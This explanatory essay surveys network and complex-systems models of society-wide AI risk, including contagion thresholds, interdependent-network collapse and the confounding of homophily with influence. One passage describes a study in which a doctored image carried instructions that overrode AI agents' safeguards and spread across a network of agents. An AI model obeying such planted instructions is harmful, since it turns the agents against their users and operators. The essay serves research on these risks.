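# What network science and complex systems methods reveal about society-wide AI risk

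## How network models, spreading models and agent-based models work

Network science studies systems as sets of things and the links between them, such as people and their friendships, banks and their loans, or computers and their connections. It is part of the study of complex systems, whose collective behaviour is hard to work out from the behaviour of any single part. Epidemiologists, physicists and sociologists developed most of its tools to study disease, markets and social movements. Researchers now apply these tools to artificial intelligence because many people and organisations rely on AI systems that exchange information with one another or share an underlying model.

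Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this misses risks that appear only when many systems interact. These include errors that pass from system to system, failures that strike many systems together because the systems are alike, and feedback loops. Other researchers ask whether AI could speed the spread of misinformation or narrow the range of opinion in a population. Researchers disagree about how much network, spreading and agent-based models can establish about these risks. Some take the models as evidence of a real fragility, others think the conclusions drawn from them go further than the data support, and others would use them as stress tests rather than forecasts.

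### Networks

A network consists of nodes and links. A node may be a person, a company or a piece of software, and a link is any relation through which one node can affect another. A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. Suppose a network has six nodes, A to F, and its only links connect A to B, C, D and E. A has degree 4 and is the hub, B to E each have degree 1, and F has degree 0. The average degree is twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes, here 8/6, or about 1.3.

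Nothing that starts at B can reach F, because no path joins them. A component is a set of nodes that are joined by paths. A giant component contains a substantial share of all the nodes, however large the network grows. When links are placed at random, a giant component appears once the average degree passes one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014), a review, explains that an infection that starts inside the giant component can in principle reach a large fraction of the network, while one that starts outside it stays small.

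Real networks seldom look random. Many have a few hubs and many nodes with very few links, and many contain tight communities in which a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a link, and this choice can affect the results. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Social Physics*, a survey of physics-style research on society, that phone calls, messages and online follows do not all record the same kind of social tie.

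### Simple contagion

In a simple contagion, one contact can be enough to pass something on. Gossip, job tips and infectious diseases are the usual examples. The standard model puts every node in one of three states: susceptible, infected or recovered. An infected node infects its susceptible neighbours at some rate and recovers at another. The most important quantity is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further cases that one case causes when everyone else is still susceptible.

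If R is below 1, every cascade dies out. The first case causes R further cases on average, those cause R², and so on, so the average cascade size is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses this formula for animal diseases that sometimes infect people. The mean outbreak is 1.1 cases when R is 0.1, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. A system below the threshold can therefore still suffer large cascades, and a small rise in R increases their average size far more when R is close to 1 than when it is lower.

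When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. A cascade can then grow until it runs short of susceptible nodes, but it can also die out by chance. In the model that Arinaminpathy and McLean use, a chain that starts with n cases dies out with probability 1/Rⁿ. When R is 2, a chain dies out half the time if it starts with one case and one time in eight if it starts with three.

These formulas take no account of who is linked to whom. When degrees are unequal, a simple contagion spreads more easily than it would if every node had the average degree. In a large network where every node has four links, a newly infected node has one link back to the node that infected it and three leading onward, so the chance of transmission along each link must exceed one in three for the contagion to keep going. If instead one node in ten is a hub with 22 links and the rest have two each, the average is still four.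 Hubs now have 55% of all link-ends, so a link followed at random leads to a hub 55% of the time, and a hub has 21 onward links. The average number of onward links rises from three to twelve, and the critical chance of transmission falls from one in three to one in twelve.

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the general rule that the critical chance is ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. A few hubs can make ⟨k²⟩ very large, and in some idealised networks of infinite size the threshold falls to zero. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are low but not zero. The rule also assumes that links are random apart from the given degrees. For infections that people can catch repeatedly, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues add that prevalence in such networks rises only slowly once the threshold is passed, which makes the result less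 alarming than it first sounds.

### Complex contagion

People catch a cold more readily than they take up a demanding habit or join a protest. In a complex contagion, a node changes only after several neighbours have changed. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same network can therefore have opposite effects. A long link between two distant groups speeds up gossip, since one contact is enough. It does little to spread a demanding norm, because a person at the far end sees one adopter among many non-adopters. Complex contagion needs several parallel links between the groups. In the paper's simulations, the type of contagion is a result, not an assumption. Undemanding norms in populations with little conformity spread much as gossip does, while demanding norms in conformist populations need reinforcement.

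Watts (2002) worked out the mathematics of one such process in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Every node starts in state 0. The experimenter switches one node to state 1 and watches what follows. Each other node switches permanently to state 1 once at least a set fraction of its neighbours are in state 1.

With a threshold of 0.18, a node switches once at least 18% of its neighbours have adopted. One adopting neighbour is 20% of the neighbourhood for a node with five links but under 17% for a node with six, so a single adopter can move only nodes with five links or fewer. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable and the others stable. A small shock can become a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes are linked to each other in a cluster that runs through the whole network. If they are scattered among stable nodes, the shock stops almost at once.

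Large cascades therefore happen only when the average number of links per node falls within a middle range. With too few links, the network breaks into fragments and nothing can travel far. With too many, almost every node is stable, because one neighbour among many has little influence. Near the upper end of the range, large cascades are rare but can reach the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of about six links each. Nearly all the shocks died out after reaching a few nodes, but one spread to the entire network, and nothing distinguished it beforehand from the others. It spread so far because, once the cascade had taken the vulnerable cluster, stable nodes had two, three or more adopting neighbours and adopted too.

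Unequal degrees also have the reverse effect in Watts's model. A network with a few hubs and many sparsely linked nodes is less vulnerable to random shocks than an even one with the same average degree, because the nodes that a single neighbour can move have few links through which to pass anything on. Differences in threshold between nodes make large cascades more likely. Whether a more connected society is more fragile therefore depends on the rule by which things spread and on where in the window the society lies.

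Data on real spreading support both kinds of contagion. Political hashtags tend to need exposure from several sources, while more ordinary content often spreads after one, according to earlier research reviewed in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026). Watts's model covers only some threshold-based adoption. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) points out that the model concerns sudden cascades from one small disturbance, whereas some real adoptions that involve thresholds reach a whole population by other routes, with people also adopting spontaneously along the way.

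Simple contagion can also look like complex contagion. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) models groups of 20 people in which every contact adds the same amount of risk, so the contagion is simple. The groups differ only in how easily the infection passes, as offices differ in ventilation. When the groups are pooled, the data appear to show a threshold, with hardly any transmission at low case numbers and then a sudden jump. This happens because the groups with many cases are mostly the ones with high transmission, so comparing low case numbers with high ones means comparing different groups. An analyst who had only the pooled data would wrongly infer social reinforcement.

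### Tipping points, feedback and heavy tails

A tipping point is a value of some condition at which a small change moves the whole system to a different state. R = 1 and both edges of Watts's window are tipping points, but some are more abrupt than others. Just past R = 1, the typical large outbreak is still modest, and it grows as R rises. Large cascades are impossible just above the upper edge of the window, but just below it they reach nearly the whole network.

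Feedback drives a system past such a point. In Watts's model, each time a node adopts, the share of adopters around its neighbors rises, which leads to further adoptions. Feedback can also slow spreading, as when people hear of an outbreak and avoid contact with others.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a simple example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Suppose two groups share a city, and members of each will live in a neighbourhood only if their group makes up at least 25% of it. Any neighbourhood with between 25% and 75% of each group stays mixed. If one group's share falls to 24%, all its members leave. They move to neighbourhoods where their own group is the majority, which may push the other group's share there below 25% and drive it out too.

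Near a tipping point, cascade sizes often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than ordinary events would suggest. At the lower edge of Watts's window, cascades at least a hundred times as large are only about ten times as rare. An average from a short record is then a poor guide to the worst case, because a single event can exceed all the earlier ones together. At the upper edge, cascades are either tiny or cover the whole network, with almost none in between to serve as a warning. Watts noted in 2002 that there was too little data on real cascades to tell which pattern, if either, fits which system. Kertész and colleagues report that the sizes of online attention cascades are heavy-tailed and hard to predict from their early course.

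### Agent-based models

The formulas above are possible because the rules are simple. When agents differ, move about or respond to several things at once, researchers usually run simulations. In an agent-based model, each of many agents follows a rule of behaviour, and researchers record the collective result. Models of banks settling their debts to each other, or of people averaging their friends' opinions, also start from nodes, links and rules and can be simulated in the same way.

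Schelling's model of segregation, which first appeared in the research report *Models of Segregation* (1969), can be run without a computer. In its simplest version, the agents are 35 stars and 35 zeros arranged in random order along a line. The line is the network, and each agent's neighbours are the four nearest agents on each side. An agent is content if at least half its neighbours are of its own kind, and a discontented agent moves to the nearest place where that holds. At the start, 26 of the 70 agents were discontented. Schelling moved them in turn from left to right, then moved those that the first round had made discontented, after which every agent was content. The line now consisted of six blocks, each all stars or all zeros. On average, 81.5% of an agent's neighbours were of its own kind, although the rule required only half.

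He then moved to a board of 13 by 16 squares with 138 pieces. A piece's neighbours were now the pieces on the eight surrounding squares. In the random starting position, an average of 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros, and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars. After all the moves, these figures had risen to about 83% and 80%.

The result of a single run could be due to chance in the starting position, so the last step is to repeat the simulation from other random starts and vary the rules one at a time. On the line, new starting orders produced between five and eight blocks, most often six. On the board, changing the order of moves altered the map considerably but had very little effect on the degree of separation. Less obviously, a group's blocks became larger as its share of the population shrank, because there were fewer places where enough of its members happened to start close together.

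The model shows that strong separation *can* arise among people who would accept an even mix, but not that any actual city became segregated this way. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that both might matter more than his own mechanism. He also concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. Kertész and colleagues raise the same problem for agent-based models in general. Many different settings of a model can reproduce the same facts, so a good match with the data does not establish that the model has the right mechanism. They ask for evidence about individual behaviour and for tests on data not used to build the model.

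### Contagion and common cause

For AI risk, the most important ambiguity of this kind is whether failures that happen together spread from one system to another or share a cause. Suppose the AI agents of ten companies break down within the same hour. This may be contagion, where one agent sent a faulty output to the next, which acted on it and passed the fault along. Or the agents may all run on one provider's model that failed, a common cause that requires nothing to pass between the companies. The list of failures looks the same in both cases. Hammond and colleagues classify error propagation and correlated failures as separate risks, and the two risks need different remedies. Checks on what agents accept from one another would interrupt the contagion but wouldn't fix a shared model. A second provider would help against the shared fault, though faults might still spread from agent to agent.

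By 2009 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected more than 400 people, mostly through close contact with sick poultry, with little or no transmission from person to person. If such infections typically came in clusters of ten, and an analyst assumed each cluster grew from a single case, the formula 1/(1 − R) would put R at 0.9, close to the level needed for a pandemic. But if the birds had infected all ten people directly, R between humans would be zero. Arinaminpathy and McLean left such shared exposure out of their model for simplicity, and reported that including it did not change their results qualitatively. It could still greatly change an estimate of R based on case counts.

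When friends adopt the same thing, one may have influenced the other, both may be responding to a shared environment, or they may have been alike to begin with and adopted it independently. Kertész and colleagues call separating these explanations a central unsolved methodological problem. Experiments that expose a random subset of people can help, as can records that follow the same people over time, but the researchers judge that no single design can separate them in every setting.

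A common cause and contagion can also act together. If a fault in a shared model disables ten companies at once, and each failure then causes 0.9 further failures on average, the expected total is 100 failures. Ten come from the common cause and ninety from contagion. To distinguish the two, an investigator needs to know when each company failed, which companies exchange data, and which ones use the shared model.

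## The case that AI makes society more fragile as a connected whole

On the systemic view, AI links parts of society that used to fail separately and makes many of them alike, so a fault can spread further or strike more places at once. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make this case in general terms in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, arguing that AI and its surroundings share five properties with financial markets, insect colonies and other complex systems.

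The first property is nonlinear growth. Between 2010 and 2024, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year. The second is emergence, the sudden appearance of abilities that nobody predicted. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Kolt and colleagues liken such jumps to water freezing. Growth and emergence make AI hard to predict, but they don't on their own make society fragile, because an unpredictable technology's failures can stay local.

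The third property is feedback, which arises when an AI system's output changes the world it later learns from. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into its next predictions. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote and use models to test the safety of other models, so errors could build up from one generation to the next.

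The fourth property is a tendency to cascades. A power cut can take down internet service, which can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect something similar where AI runs infrastructure. If AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs, a malfunction could feed back to its source. They also count it as a cascading effect when a small defect in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products depend, shows up in all those products, although here the defect is a common cause. Feedback and cascades together produce the fifth property, tail risk, meaning rare events with very large losses. The whole argument is limited by how connected the AI is, since AI that works in a closed setting, with few links to other systems, probably poses less severe risks.

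### How AI agents could change a network

Hammond and colleagues expect that when AI agents replace people as the nodes of a network, the network will become larger, because software is easy to copy, and faster, because agents act faster than people. They also expect each node to have more links, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner.

In standard spreading models, these changes have different effects. Adding nodes raises the largest possible loss but hardly affects whether a cascade keeps growing, which depends on the links and the chance of transmission. Speed matters mainly because it leaves people less time to step in. Extra links help spread a simple contagion, such as a malicious instruction that a single message can pass on, but in Watts's model too many links stop a cascade. The effect of extra links between AI agents therefore depends a lot on how the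 agents weigh what others tell them.

In a small experiment on the spread of errors, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, answering the questions from the new text after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers lost each time. Both models are now old, and the experiment shows gradual decay along a single chain, without the branching that a cascade needs. Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that did find branching. In a network of up to a million agents, one doctored image carried instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards and spread through their routine exchanges. The number of steps it took to reach the whole network grew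 only with the logarithm of the network's size, as it does when R is well above 1.

Agents that learn from one another can also destabilise a system when there is no fault to pass on. Q-learning is a standard method for learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. A single learner settles on the best policy under modest conditions, but several learners with partly conflicting interests can cycle indefinitely. In some learning models, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents grows, so tiny differences at the start lead to quite different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the frontier AI systems of early 2025, and they acknowledge that most of this work concerns simple learners in small, abstract games.

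### Two networks that depend on each other

The most frequently borrowed mathematical result in this literature comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The paper models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired at random with one computer. A node in either network works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

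The experimenter removes a random share of the stations. Their computers fail, which cuts other computers off from the giant component. The stations that need those computers then fail, and failures spread back and forth until no more nodes fail.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, k the average degree, and P the share still working at the end. In a single random network,

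P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working part. With two networks, a node needs such a link in both, which squares the bracket:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

When P is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is close to pkP. A working part can therefore exist as long as pk is above 1, so the threshold for p is 1/k, or 25% of nodes when the average degree is 4. As the share of surviving nodes falls towards 25%, the working part shrinks smoothly to zero.

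When P is small, the right-hand side of the second equation is close to pk²P², which is far smaller than P. A small working part therefore cannot sustain itself, so the working part drops suddenly from a large size to zero. The drop comes at p = 2.4554/k. When the average degree k is 4, this is about 61%, which corresponds to an initial loss of 39% of the nodes. At that point 31% of the nodes still work, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves almost none. A single network with the same initial loss would keep about 54% of its nodes working.

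Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they stop helping when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of this work, also describes simulations with 128,000 nodes. In these, close to the threshold, the damage passes through many stages with little further loss before the working part suddenly vanishes. Weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual, as happens when 10% of the nodes in each network depend on the other network rather than 80%. Emergency power for some of the computers would weaken the coupling in this way.

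These results follow from the model's assumptions and are less closely tied to real events. Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with the blackout that struck Italy on 28 September 2003. Their map shows the real positions of power stations and servers, but they assumed that each server depended on the nearest station. The sequence of failures on the map comes from running the model, not from records of the blackout.

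### The objection from power engineers

When a line in an electrical grid fails, its current shifts to other paths according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, so the next component to fail may be hundreds of miles away rather than next to it. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out these laws. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and computed the size of each blackout with a model that approximates the physics. They also computed the drop in the number of generators that an average node can reach, using only the map of links.

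Across all the simulations, the correlation between the two was only 0.477, and for random failures it was 0.21. Losing the ten busiest nodes caused an average blackout of 72%, against 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. An earlier study that used only the map of links had concluded that failures at lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, and it had attracted attention from governments and the press. However, Hines and colleagues studied single grids, so their result does not directly apply to the theory of coupled networks.

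Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the effect of coupling two networks. They joined the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network of nearly the same layout, varied the share of nodes that were connected across the two networks, and disabled 5% of nodes at random. In a version of the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, more coupling always did harm. In two models with realistic power flows, more coupling always helped, because the communication network let a control centre see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before they failed. This held even when communication equipment could lose power. Coupling did harm in only one model with realistic power flows, where the failure of a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment beside it. Korkali and colleagues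 call that case extreme and contrary to industry design standards.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) takes a middle position, treating a second network as a reservoir for the first network's extra load. In one case, adding some links between the two networks cut the chance of a large cascade by 70%, but adding too many was harmful.

The best reply to the engineers is the extreme case in the Polish study, in which the failure of one node stops its partner. In that case, coupling is dangerous in both the physical model and the simple one. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) defines interdependent networks as those whose nodes need each other to function, and describes the abrupt collapse as a property of that class. Adding physics can also make a system look more fragile. Without any communication network, the Polish grid was much more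 fragile in the physical model than in a simple contagion model.

Whether AI makes society more fragile therefore depends on the kind of link it creates. An AI service is a dangerous link if a hospital cannot admit patients without it, but not if the hospital can switch to paper, and a service that spots trouble early may make the hospital safer. Fully dependent random networks have been proven to collapse abruptly, but the claim that AI is coupling society's networks in this way remains an analogy, because neither Kolt and colleagues nor Hammond and colleagues map the dependencies. The 61% figure cannot be applied to AI until someone has established which organisations stop working when which services fail. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) does not establish this either. It identifies risks by constructing scenarios, such as an electricity market in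 which AI trading agents follow the herd, and describes research on the subject as just beginning.

### Small harms that accumulate

Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, have mostly imagined one decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine escaping control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes that many smaller AI harms could instead wear down economic, political and social systems until a shock that these systems could once have absorbed makes them collapse permanently. Grey and Segerie (2025) use the same distinction to sort systemic risks in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter.

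Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust blocks a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

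Whether harms pile up like this depends on how fast society repairs them. If AI does two points of new damage a year and society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, the damage levels off at ten points. If the repair rate drops to 5%, it levels off at 40. The argument therefore depends on repair weakening as damage grows, and Kasirzadeh does assume that the world becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate. This is plausible, since people who distrust their institutions are hard to organise in a crisis, but Kasirzadeh gives no measurements to support it. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these feedbacks and validate them against historical data and experiments. The paper also cites Buldyrev and colleagues for the claim that local failures overload other components, but nodes in their model fail when they lose connections or partners,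 not when they are overloaded.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that they cause collapse beyond repair, because societies continued to function. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. The reply is that this complexity is a reason to monitor for early warning signals of critical thresholds. Such signals may be hard to find, because in the coupled-network simulations the damage almost stops growing just before everything fails.

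### Early action and the legal meaning of systemic risk

Kolt and colleagues draw three proposals from their argument, all of which remain in the journal version, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025). The first is that regulators should be able to act early and at scale. Closing a border is most effective at containing a pandemic when there are few cases and little evidence, so the case for strong action can weaken as knowledge improves. Human inspectors cannot keep track of a trading tool that thousands of firms use, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its faults.

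The second proposal is for rules to adapt as information comes in, using open-ended standards instead of lists that try to foresee every case. Hammond and colleagues suggest measures of this kind for groups of agents, such as forced pauses when behaviour crosses a limit, or control over whether models update at the same time. A drawback is that flexible frameworks can also be revoked. Kolt and colleagues include the US executive order on AI safety of October 2023 in their list of adaptable frameworks, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

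Their third proposal is to let regulators act on less evidence. A regulator might tighten safety standards on the interim results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The argument is that harm can grow exponentially during a delay, while the cost of acting early grows only in proportion to time. If a fault doubles its reach every week, waiting four weeks multiplies the damage by 16, whereas four weeks of an extra safeguard cost four times as much as one. But this holds only while R is above 1. Below that, the usual objection to precaution, that it gives up the benefits of new technology, still applies. Kolt and colleagues leave it to future work to establish which AI systems have an R above 1.

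The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the valuechain", from a model to the products built on it. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

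Kolt and colleagues criticize this definition for largely ignoring cascades, but they quote it without its clause on spreading. That clause covers a fault that passes from a shared model to its users (a common-cause failure), but it does not clearly cover failures that spread between separate systems.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object mainly to how the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, where the concept comes from, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, and it arises from how institutions interact. A small model deep inside critical infrastructure may therefore pose more systemic risk than a large one that few people use. Under the Act, a model can also lose its systemic status when a better one appears, even if its use hasn't changed. Chatbots' false statements fit the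 Act's definition poorly because they tend to become rarer as models advance. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria instead: the scale of the damage, harm to society beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity, which includes the connections that let failures spread. These criteria cover much more than cascades. The group counts large-scale discrimination and AI's contribution to climate change as systemic, and both can do great harm without one system's failure causing another's. Evidence from contagion models is barely relevant to these cases. Hacker and colleagues would still let lawmakers use training compute or company size to decide who has legal duties, provided the law defines the risk itself by its effects.

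## The case that these models claim more than their data can show

Sceptics dispute whether data on a real population can support a claim about how that population works, though few dispute the mathematics of contagion and cascades. Inferring such a claim from the data can go wrong in at least four ways, and the best-documented example concerns body weight.

### Similar people form ties

In *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, Christakis and Fowler (2007) studied 12,067 people connected to the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%) if someone they had named as a friend became obese in the same interval. Obese people also clustered in the network. Their contacts were about 45% more likely to be obese than if obesity had been scattered over the same network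 at random. The figure was about 20% for contacts of contacts and 10% one step further out.

Christakis and Fowler tried to rule out shared surroundings and homophily, the tendency of people to choose friends who resemble them, as explanations for why friends gained weight together. To account for homophily, they adjusted for each friend's earlier weight. They also found that friends who lived hundreds of miles away mattered as much as those nearby, while immediate neighbours had no detectable effect. If a new fast-food restaurant had made both friends gain weight, it should not have mattered which of them had named the other as a friend. But they found an association only when the person had named the friend, not when only the friend had named the person.

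Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed why such checks cannot settle the matter. In their example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. They met through a love of roller-coasters, because both are thrill-seekers. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey seeks thrills, which makes it more likely that Ian does too, and so that Ian will jump. Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him.

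Adjusting for Ian's own past doesn't solve the problem, because his past only partly reveals his character. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unmeasured trait affects both friendship and behaviour, observational data alone are not enough to separate influence from similarity. An analyst must make strong extra assumptions or measure the part of the trait that drives either the friendships or the behaviour. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates how hard this is with two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose injuries then change their weight. To account for this, a researcher would have to think of asking about injuries.

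Comparing the two directions of a friendship doesn't separate influence from similarity either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who each had a hidden trait and did not influence one another. People with similar traits were more likely to be acquainted, and each person named one friend, favoring acquaintances near the middle of the trait's range. The named friend's estimated effect on the person who named them exceeded the reverse effect in about 77% of 5,000 runs. Without bias, this would have happened in about half the runs.

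Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, accept that their method assumes no unmeasured similarity that also affects the outcome, but they doubt that the conditions behind the 77% figure are common in real societies. They also cite simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends on a hidden trait and the method still detected influence reliably. The two sets of simulations are compatible, because a method can work under many forms of hidden similarity and fail under others. The Framingham data do not show which form applies there.

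*Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) applied standard methods for estimating network effects to traits that should not spread, using data on between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents. A friend's acne appeared to raise a person's odds of acne by 62%, and a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%. Having taller friends also appeared to make a person taller. All three effects shrank and lost statistical significance after adjustment for shared surroundings.

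This test is weaker than its reputation suggests. The confidence intervals for acne and headaches both include no effect, so only the height result was statistically significant. Christakis and Fowler add that the adolescents reported their own height, and that friends who share habits of diet, exercise or smoking might affect one another's growth a little. A sensitivity analysis by VanderWeele, which they cite, is a better reply. It estimated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away each result. The results for contagion of obesity and of giving up smoking were "reasonably robust", those for happiness and loneliness were less so, and the height, acne and headache effects were easy to explain away. The obesity finding may therefore be correct, but its size depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. The evidence for spread over three steps is weaker still because,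 as Christakis and Fowler acknowledge, it concerns clustering, not influence.

An experimenter can eliminate homophily by choosing who is linked to whom. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and placed each at random in a network of anonymous "health buddies". In one kind of network, a person's buddies were also buddies of each other. In the other, everyone had the same number of buddies but the links were random. When a participant joined a health forum, their buddies received an invitation to join. The forum was closed to outsiders, so advertising and news could not explain who joined.

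In six paired trials, the behaviour reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and a third increased the likelihood further, but by less. This is direct evidence of complex contagion, although joining a free website on the advice of strangers is very different from changing one's diet or politics.

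Later experiments used real social ties. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) analysed a nationwide marketing trial that randomly exposed people to one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Signals from two friends reinforced each other in a way that separate simple contagions could not explain. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reported a trial that gave health education to randomly chosen households in Honduran villages and followed 24,702 people. The effects reached the friends of friends of those who were taught. But only 18 of 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices showed a significant effect on untreated people, and knowledge spread more easily than behaviour.

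These experiments show that social contagion exists, which the most extreme sceptics deny. They do not make estimates from observational data reliable, because evidence of influence in one setting is a poor guide to how much of a correlation in another setting is due to influence. The same problem arises for AI whenever companies that exchange data also tend to buy the same model. However, researchers can randomly assign links between AI agents far more easily than they can assign human friendships.

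### Different mechanisms can produce the same curve

Many network papers start from the claim that real networks are scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−α), a power law. If α is 2.5, nodes with degree 10 are about 5.7 times as common as nodes with degree 20, and nodes with degree 1,000 are about 5.7 times as common as nodes with degree 2,000. The claim matters for cascades because the threshold for a simple contagion falls to zero in some infinite networks, including those with α between 2 and 3.

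A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and for years researchers often took a roughly straight line as proof of one. Other distributions can look nearly straight too, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied stricter statistical tests to nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only about 4% met their most demanding standard. For most networks, a log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law, and social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

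Defenders of scale-free models replied that the tests were too strict. *Scale-free networks well done* (Voitalov et al., 2019) argues that no real network follows a pure power law, and that the definition of "scale-free" should depend only on how the degree distribution behaves at very high degrees. By that standard, scale-free networks are not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (Serafino et al., 2021) examines about 200 networks and attributes many departures from a power law to the networks' limited size. It still finds marked departures in infrastructure, transport and social networks, the kinds that matter most for society-wide risk.

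Much of this dispute is about definitions, and someone analyzing cascades can often avoid it. The threshold formula from Pastor-Satorras and colleagues uses only the average degree and the average squared degree, which can both be computed from a complete map of the network. If these are 4 and 100, the critical chance of transmission is 4/96, or about 4%, whichever curve best fits the distribution of degrees. The choice of curve matters when someone extrapolates from a partial map to hubs that nobody has observed. Such extrapolation is tempting for AI services because most of their contracts and dependencies are private.

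Even a perfect fit to a power law would not show how a network got its shape. A common explanation for power laws is that popular nodes attract new links because they are already popular. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this on Moltbook, a discussion site intended for AI agents, during its first twelve days. Upvotes were extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992, compared with 0.601 for posts. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality, and values close to 1 mean that almost everything goes to a few accounts. Accounts that joined early also collected far more votes, which Price and colleagues read as a sign of the rich getting richer. But this comparison does not correct for the extra days that early accounts had to gather votes. It was also unclear which accounts were run by agents and which by people.

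In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people of two social types mostly had friends of their own type. Each person picked one of two options by a coin toss, and from then on people almost always copied a randomly chosen friend. Neither type had any preference, but after 3,000 rounds of copying, one option had become associated with one type. In one run, the association became statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. A researcher who surveyed this population at a single moment could easily invent a reason why one type favoured one option.

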